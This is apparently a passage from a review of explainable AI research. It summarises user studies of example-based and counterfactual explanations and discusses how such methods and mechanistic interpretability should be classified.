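In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations helped 32 students predict a classifier's output. The classifiers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, or whether a person earned over $50,000. In one test, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited version of a case, first without and then with an explanation of the original. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions, so students couldn't succeed just by guessing the true answer.

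The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the five methods. The first two columns group the answers by type of data, and the last two group the same answers by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Most similar prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Steps to a counterfactual | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |

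Only LIME on income data and prototypes on edited cases had statistically significant effects. Both estimates are uncertain by about 9 points either way, and with 20 comparisons across the five methods, about one would look significant by chance. The prototype explanations also listed important features, so the example may not account for the whole effect. Prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the case they are judging.

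The students' ratings were a poor guide to these results. Students gave prototypes the lowest average rating on the income data, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that those who rated an explanation more highly made better predictions.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared examples with rules. They asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine having it and using a system that advised a higher or lower dose of insulin. One group saw a rule with the threshold that had decided the advice, such as a temperature. Another saw two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which the opposite had. A third group saw no explanation.

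After 18 practice cases, participants in one study judged 30 new ones without explanations. Those who had seen rules were better at identifying the factor behind the system's advice, while those who had seen examples did no better than the group without explanations. With examples, two past situations can differ in several ways, and the reader has to work out which difference mattered. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice. Participants' ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the advice (−0.007).

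Real examples have helped people predict which photographs activate a unit in an image network, though mainly for extreme activations. There is less evidence that a few examples teach people how a whole model behaves.

### Following the model and catching its errors

In a second experiment with 45 other people, van der Waa and colleagues used a system that was wrong a third of the time. Participants learned during practice that it made mistakes. Both rules and examples made people follow its advice more often, but neither significantly improved their decisions. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

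Examples did better in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-six people judged either incomes or professions, first alone and then with a model's prediction and an explanation. The explanation was either LIME or the two most similar training cases, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer.

The table combines the two tasks and shows the percentage of correct answers.

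| Model's prediction | Before LIME | With LIME | Before examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 | 88 | 68 | 88 |
| Wrong | 40 | 21 | 49 | 44 |

When the model was right, people were as accurate with LIME as with examples. When it was wrong, people using LIME gave up many of their own correct answers, while people using examples kept most of theirs.

The true answers probably explain much of this difference. People had examples in 78 cases where the model was wrong. In 23 of these, the model had also misclassified both similar cases, which never happened in the 130 cases where it was right. Participants answered correctly in 20 of those 23 cases, but in only 14 of the other 55. The similar cases therefore warned people that the model was unreliable for this kind of input. People need both the model's predictions and the true answers to get this warning, and those in Correll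 and colleagues' bar exam experiment didn't see the predictions.

Chen and colleagues call their numerical results exploratory. Most participants had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning, and nobody saw the model's prediction without an explanation. The chosen cases also included unusually many model errors. The model was right in 62.5% of them, and people who saw examples did better, scoring about 71% on each task. On ordinary test data, the models were right 80.8% of the time for income and 75.4% for professions. If people had seen right and wrong predictions in those proportions and handled each kind as well as they did in the study, they would have scored about 81% and 76%, nearly the same as the models.

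*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that an explanation can improve decisions only if it adds relevant information people don't already have, which would explain why results vary so much. In its analysis of two earlier experiments, explanations helped people detect deceptive texts but did little to help them judge sentiment, where the explanations added almost nothing to people's own judgments. The true answers in Chen and colleagues' study were new information of this kind.

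### Prototype networks

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet. GradCAM produces a heatmap for an ordinary network after training, while BagNet is itself a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. In total, 950 online workers took part, 50 for each combination of method and task.

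In one task, participants saw a model's prediction of a bird's species with an explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the correct one, with a 25% chance of guessing right. The species names were hidden so that people had to use the explanations. The last column covers only images that the model had classified correctly.

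| Method | Right predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Correct species chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but the study had no group without explanations, so people may have tended to believe the model even without them. The results show that an intrinsic explanation isn't necessarily easier to use than a post-hoc one, since GradCAM, a post-hoc method, did best at helping people choose the right species.

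People and the networks also disagreed about which image parts were similar. For ProtoTree, the correlation between human and network similarity ratings was only 0.06. This undermines the claim that such networks compare images as people do.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in the HIVE study weren't shown the networks' similarity scores and had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. Kim and colleagues, who created HIVE, had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found them overwhelming. Showing the scores might have helped people follow ProtoPNet's calculation, but it wouldn't have made the matched parts look more alike.

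Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### A clinical test of prototypes

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a prototype network with nine sonographers, who specialize in ultrasound, and one obstetric doctor. The clinicians estimated how far pregnancies had progressed from ultrasound images, judging 65 images at each of three stages:

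| Stage | Average error (days) |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 |
| With the estimate and prototypes | 14.3 |

The model's estimates clearly helped, but the further improvement with prototypes was not statistically significant. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

The averages hide large differences between clinicians. One agreed with the model 49% of the time without prototypes and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate with prototypes. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, whereas students' ratings in Hase and Bansal's study didn't predict their success. Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict which clinicians would benefit.

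The prototypes slightly increased clinicians' confidence in their own estimates, but not their trust in the model. Some found the prototypes confusing or noticed that the model assessed images differently from a clinician. After the study, participants were also less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their work. The study therefore does not support the usual claim that explanations increase experts' trust, though ten people are too few to rule out a small effect. The task was also unusual for the participants, who had no training in estimating age by eye.

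### Counterfactuals and understanding

Warren and colleagues tested counterfactuals with 127 people and a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another saw causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a control group saw only the result. Everyone predicted the app's decision for 40 cases, with feedback and any explanation after each one, and then for 40 more without either.

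| Group | Correct predictions (%) | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4 | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0 | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals improved people's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over seeing the result alone, or about two more correct answers in 40. They did not improve accuracy significantly more than causal explanations did, but people found them more satisfying and trusted them more. This preference was much larger than any difference in what people learned.

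Other studies disagree on whether counterfactuals help at all. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews them and finds "mixed support". This may be because counterfactuals take effort. Psychologists have found that people look at several pictures when they hear a counterfactual, but only one when they hear a causal statement. People also come up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactuals when they imagine a misfortune. Counterfactual thinking is natural, but it isn't necessarily people's first or easiest way to explain something.

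In the alcohol experiment, people predicted the app's output more accurately when considering categories, such as whether someone's stomach was full, than quantities, such as weight. They improved from the first set of cases to the second only for categories. Counterfactuals about quantities such as income and debt may therefore be harder to learn from than they seem.

Counterfactuals can also affect what people believe about the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) describes two experiments with a system that predicted salaries. Seeing counterfactuals made people more likely to think that the features the system used affect real salaries. Telling people that AI systems learn correlations, which may not be causal, weakened this effect. A bank that offers counterfactuals could add a similar warning.

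### Generated images

To test image counterfactuals, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, created two types of abstract animal made of blocks. Leg position determined an animal's type, but colour and block shape were also correlated with type. By changing one attribute at a time, the researchers measured how much each affected the classifier. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour and 3.9% for shape.

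The 240 participants had to identify which attributes the classifier used. Each saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted by the classifier's output
- counterfactual images that changed gradually from one type to the other
- groups of images showing concepts that an algorithm had found in the network

The counterfactuals did about as well overall as the sorted grid, though they helped people identify some attributes more accurately. The concepts did worse than the grid. These counterfactuals had an advantage over most generated ones because the classifier could turn its own internal representations back into images without a second model. Since even they did no better overall than the grid, methods that need a separate generator should have to pass the same comparison.

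Sixt and colleagues also noticed in pilot studies that people approved a model for use even when they knew it was biased, so finding a problem doesn't guarantee that someone will act on it.

Real examples also helped people in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), which asked participants to identify a flawed game-playing program. They were significantly more successful when shown either generated game scenes or similar real ones. Participants often said that highlights marking the differences between scenes helped more than the scenes themselves, so presentation may matter as much as how the example was made.

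Counterfactual images can help people learn a task as well as understand a model. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal, Wu and colleagues found that people learned to distinguish bird species better when they saw counterfactuals alongside ordinary training examples. The counterfactuals replaced a region of one bird's photograph with a region from another's, which pointed learners to a difference between the species.

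Medical researchers have started showing generated counterfactuals to specialists, but they often ask only whether the images are realistic. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), six radiologists assessed 100 artificial breast X-rays without lesions. Their ratings can help improve the generator, but testing clinical benefit would require measuring whether the images help radiologists find cancers or notice the classifier's mistakes.

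### Newer systems and recent reviews

Most of these experiments used models that are weak by today's standards, and people's need for explanations may change as models improve. If a model is usually better than its user, following it blindly is often a good strategy, and explanations are most valuable when they reveal its occasional errors.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The sonographers' results show the same pattern, although their model was not generative.

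Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI in experiments where it provided explanations. This is more encouraging than many earlier studies, but they caution that the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. They also don't separate examples from other kinds of explanation, so their result can't show that examples cause the improvement.

Over-reliance remains a problem in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Three of those 11 still reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time.

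## Where examples and generated explanations belong

Researchers may learn little about counterfactuals from a study of similar cases, although many surveys classify both as "example-based". Other surveys separate the two, and some place the same method in different categories.

### One method, several labels

Speith found that the surveys' labels for counterfactual explanations had nothing in common. McDermid and colleagues call them example-based. Belle and Papantonis call them local, but describe them in a section on simplification, their term for surrogate models. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) classifies methods that select cases from the data or create new ones as example-based, which is consistent with McDermid and colleagues' label.

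An explanation can be both "local" and "example-based", since the first term describes its scope and the second its output. The counterfactual "An income of 40 would have been enough" is about a single applicant, and it also describes a data point. Classifying counterfactuals as "simplification" is harder to defend, because finding or checking one doesn't require building a simpler model.

The online textbook that contains *Methods Overview* no longer groups example-based methods together. An early edition, *Interpretable machine learning*, had a chapter on example-based explanations that covered counterfactuals, adversarial examples, prototypes and criticisms, and influential examples. Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning (Second Edition)* still has a chapter of that name in its contents list, but the methods appear in other chapters. In the 2025 edition, counterfactuals are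 local methods, prototypes are global methods, influential and adversarial examples come under neural networks, and prototype networks are among the models that are interpretable by design.

The new arrangement suits readers who already know the scope they need. Someone explaining a single loan decision will find counterfactuals next to LIME and SHAP. But the "neural networks" category is too narrow for influential examples, since influence functions come from statistics and Koh and Liang used them on a logistic regression. The arrangement also separates adversarial examples from counterfactuals, although the same search can produce either.

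A more consistent arrangement could group explanations by their form, by the question they answer or by the source of their evidence. Four cases show how well each principle works:

- **A retrieved opposite case:** the colleague with an income of 30 and a debt of 4, who got the loan.
- **A generated counterfactual image:** a face to which a diffusion model has added glasses, changing the classifier's answer.
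- **A prototype inside a network:** the picture of a cardinal's crest that ProtoPNet compares with part of a new photograph.
- **A feature visualization:** an image that an algorithm has constructed to activate one unit strongly.

### Grouping by form

*Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter from an earlier version of Molnar's textbook, has a category for methods that return existing or new data points. All four cases belong in this category if parts of images count as examples, as they do for Poché and colleagues.

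These cases are grouped together because they all require the recipient to make sense of a whole data point. In practice, this is usually easy for a picture or a short text, but not for a table row with hundreds of features.

Form also keeps retrieved and generated counterfactuals together, which is reasonable because they can be solutions to the same problem. In Poché and colleagues' definition,

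counterfactual = the x in C closest to the query, among those with a different prediction.

The result is a natural example if C contains only the training data, and usually a generated one if C contains every possible input. For the refused applicant, the closest approved case in the bank's records might be the colleague, at a distance of 6. The closest possible input that would be approved has an income of 32 and a debt of 6, at a distance of about 4.5.

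However, classifying an example by its form ignores how it relates to the query and the model. A past applicant's record could be a similar case, a prototype, an influential example or a counterfactual, or even two of these at once. Jin and colleagues define a similar example as one that shares features with the query, whatever its prediction, and a counterfactual example as one that shares features but has a different prediction. A past applicant who shares features with the query but received a different prediction fits both definitions.

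It is also unclear which explanations count as example-based. A counterfactual can be given as a data point ("income 40, debt 10") or as a change to one feature ("earn 10 thousand more"), and the applicant learns the same thing from either. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* puts visualizations of what a network detects under "model internals", although a constructed image is a new data point, just as a generated counterfactual is.

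### Grouping by question

Liao and colleagues argue that whether an explanation is suitable depends on the user's question. By this principle, the colleague's record and the face with glasses belong together because both answer "What would change the result?" The prototype answers "Which learned example does this resemble?", and the feature visualization answers "What does this unit respond to?"

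The question an explanation answers also separates counterfactuals from semi-factuals, which its form cannot do. Poché and colleagues define a semi-factual as the case in a set C that is farthest from the query among those with the same prediction. If incomes go up to 100 thousand and debts up to 50 thousand, the farthest refused applicant has an income of 100 thousand and a debt of 50 thousand. That is little help to someone who wants to know whether a raise of 8 thousand would be enough. Poché and colleagues therefore add that a semi-factual should be near the decision boundary, in the direction of the nearest case with the opposite result.

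Grouping by question splits up the example-based family. For "what if" questions, Liao and Varshney suggest partial dependence and individual conditional expectation plots, which contain no examples. A plot of the refused applicant's score against income would cross 0 at an income of 40, so it would show the counterfactual as well as the score at other incomes. The split isn't a problem if the aim is to help someone choose a method, because they could use either the plot or the counterfactual.

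A more serious problem is that "What would change the result?" is ambiguous. Someone could change the applicant's income, delete a past borrower's record and retrain the model, or alter a number inside a neural network. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call the methods for studying these changes feature, data and component attribution. They argue that the methods use much the same techniques and differ mainly in what they vary. Data Shapley applies SHAP's approach to training examples instead of features, and Neuron Shapley applies it to neurons. Similarly, datamodels apply LIME's approach to training data.

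The answers share the same mathematics but aren't interchangeable. The applicant can pay off a debt but can't delete another borrower's record. Classifying explanations by the question they answer therefore works well only if the question specifies what may change.

### Grouping by source of evidence

The third principle groups explanations by what supports them: training data, queries to the model, the model's internals or a separate generator. The four cases now come apart:

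- The bank's records supply the colleague's figures, and a query to the model confirms the approval.
- The diffusion model supplies the face with glasses, and a query to the classifier confirms the new label.
- ProtoPNet's own calculation supplies the similarity score, and a training image supplies the picture of the crest.
- The network's gradients guide the construction of the feature visualization, along with any regularizer or generator.

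This principle is the most useful for finding errors. For example, it distinguishes MMD-critic's prototypes, which can come from the data alone, from ProtoPNet's, which the model uses to calculate its predictions.

Vaeth and colleagues use a generator in place of the unknown distribution of real images, so it provides evidence about what faces look like, not about the classifier. The objection to explaining one black box with another therefore applies to the choice of image, not to the label the classifier gives it.

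Source is a poor basis for the main categories, though. It puts the colleague's record and the constructed point with an income of 32 and a debt of 6 in different categories, although the applicant would use them the same way. Most methods also need more than one source. For example, finding similar cases with a network's hidden layer requires both the training data and the network's internals.

A taxonomy should classify explanations mainly by the question they answer, including what may change, because an explanation that answers the wrong question is useless however good its evidence. It should then record the source of each claim, as in Zhong's framework. Form matters most when designers decide how to present the result.

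### Where each kind fits

The table applies these distinctions to the main kinds of example and to explanations written by language models. It mostly follows Poché and colleagues for natural examples. "Outputs" means that a method only needs to run the model and read the results.

| Kind | Stage | Scope | Access | Source of the example or text | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar case | post-hoc, or intrinsic if the model predicts from neighbours | local | outputs or internals | training data | Which known cases resemble this one? |
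| Prototype chosen from data | post-hoc, or no model involved | global | none, outputs or internals | training data | What is typical? |
| Prototype in a network | intrinsic | local and global | internals | training data | Which learned example does this resemble? |
| Influential example | post-hoc | local or global | internals or retraining | training data | Which training data affected the model? |
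| Retrieved counterfactual | post-hoc | local | outputs | training data | What change to the input would change the result? |
| Constructed counterfactual | post-hoc | local | outputs, often gradients | optimization | What change to the input would change the result? |
| Generated counterfactual image | post-hoc | local | outputs, usually gradients | generative model | What visible change would change the result? |
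| Semi-factual | post-hoc | local | outputs | training data or optimization | What could change without changing the result? |
| Adversarial example | post-hoc | local | outputs or gradients | optimization | What tiny change would fool the model? |
| A unit's strongest real examples | post-hoc | global, for one unit | internals | existing dataset | What does this unit respond to? |
| Feature visualization | post-hoc | global, for a unit or class | internals | optimization, sometimes a generator | What does this unit or class respond to? |
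| Reworded explanation | post-hoc | same as the original method | same as the original method | language model | Same as the original method |
| Text edited to test a model | post-hoc | local, or global if averaged | outputs | language model | How does this concept affect the result? |
| Reasons written after an answer | post-hoc | local | outputs | the model itself | What reasons does the model give? |
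| Reasoning written before an answer | during prediction | local | outputs | the model itself | What steps did the model write down? |

Some entries in the table depend on how "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" are defined. TracIn finds influential examples using checkpoints saved during training. Poché and colleagues call it "intrinsic", their word for methods that need preparation during training but don't affect the finished model. The table lists it as post-hoc because it analyzes a model that wasn't designed to be readable. An auditor who receives only the finished model can't use TracIn, because it needs the saved checkpoints.

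### Mechanistic interpretability

Feature visualizations lead to mechanistic interpretability, a field that the older surveys hardly cover. It studies the computations inside neural networks and tries to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports a comparison with reverse engineering, in which a programmer works out what a compiled program does. Much of this research looks for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that can carry out a particular task. For example, a circuit might combine units that detect windows, wheels and car bodies into one that detects cars.

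Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc and model-specific. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead call it a third kind, neither post-hoc nor interpretable by design. In their account, post-hoc explanations seem to correlate with a model's behaviour, whereas mechanistic explanations should recover the process behind it.

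That description of post-hoc explanation is too narrow, since a counterfactual can be exactly true of a model. If "post-hoc" only means "after training", mechanistic interpretability is post-hoc too, because researchers apply it to trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do identify an important difference between two standards for explanations. Behavioural faithfulness, another name for fidelity, requires an explanation's outputs to match the model's. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match.

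They count an explanation as mechanistic if it meets four criteria:

- **Model-level:** it explains the network itself, not a larger system around it, such as the procedure that chooses words from a language model's probabilities.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the model.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows a continuous chain of causes, without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

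By these criteria, reading a model's chain of thought isn't mechanistic interpretability, because it explains the system's behaviour at the level of the text. Concept-based methods don't qualify either, because they don't trace the whole chain of causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that such methods may still be useful.

### Changing inputs and changing activations

Researchers can change a model's input, as with a counterfactual input, or change an activation in the middle of the calculation. In an interchange intervention, described in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they run a network on one input, copy part of its internal representation, and insert the copy while the network processes another input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patching" as another name for this, though some researchers also use the term for deleting activations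 or transforming them in other ways.

Suppose that two small networks calculate the bank's score. Each has two units, neither of which replaces negative values with zero, and subtracts the second unit and then 2 from the first:

- In network A, the first unit is 0.1 × income and the second is 0.2 × debt.
- In network B, the first unit is 0.1 × income − 0.1 × debt and the second is 0.1 × debt.

The two networks give the same score as each other for every applicant, so no counterfactual input can tell them apart. Reducing the refused applicant's debt from 10 to 4 raises the score from −1 to 0.2 in both. The table shows what happens when a researcher keeps the applicant's figures the same but replaces one activation with the value computed for the colleague, whose debt is 4.

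| Network | Applicant's units | Colleague's units | Score after copying the first unit | Score after copying the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 2 | 3 and 0.8 | −1 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 and 1 | 2.6 and 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

In network A, the whole effect of the lower debt passes through the second unit, while in network B half of it passes through each unit. An explanation of network A would be behaviourally faithful to network B, but not explanatorily faithful.

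Claims about both kinds of change are falsifiable, because anyone with the necessary access can run the model and check the result. Both can also be model-level. However, "a debt of 4 would have been enough" refers only to an input and an output. It identifies a cause but none of the steps leading to the effect, so it isn't causal-mechanistic. It also fails the ontic criterion, which requires an explanation to refer to something inside the network.

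The copied activation is a real quantity in the network, so it does better on the ontic criterion. Giving it a name, such as "debt burden", would need further evidence. But a single patch isn't a complete mechanistic explanation either, because it establishes only one causal step. Two patches are nearly enough to explain network A, while a large network could need thousands.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka set a looser boundary for mechanistic methods. They describe intervention-based methods as altering "the network or its inputs", which could make any counterfactual a mechanistic method. Classifying a counterfactual this way is reasonable only if researchers also observe what the new input changes inside the network.

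Despite these differences, the experiments all change one thing, keep the rest fixed and compare the outputs. Zhang and colleagues use the category "direct perturbation" for covering part of an image, retraining without one example and tracing effects through a network's components. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, likewise attributes a common interventional logic to several ways of changing activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) goes further and lists both LIME and circuit explanations among the methods that one theory of causal models can unify.

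With either kind of change, the network's response may not reflect how it normally works. LIME's altered photographs may be unlike the training data, and a patched network may contain a combination of activations that no real input would produce.

Counterfactuals can also supply the activations for patching. The colleague was a good source because only the debt differed. Copying network B's first unit from the past applicant who had an income of 36 and a debt of 7 would have mixed the effects of income and debt. Feature visualizations can help earlier, by suggesting which units to test.

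Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses two research groups that studied the same task and produced apparently valid but mutually inconsistent mechanistic explanations of the same model.

The extra work is most worthwhile when someone needs to know how a model will behave on untested inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that there are too many possible inputs for an explanation based only on behaviour to cover each one, so it has to leave some out or group them together. But the refused applicant is asking about a single input, and can get an exact answer without knowing whether the bank uses network A or network B.
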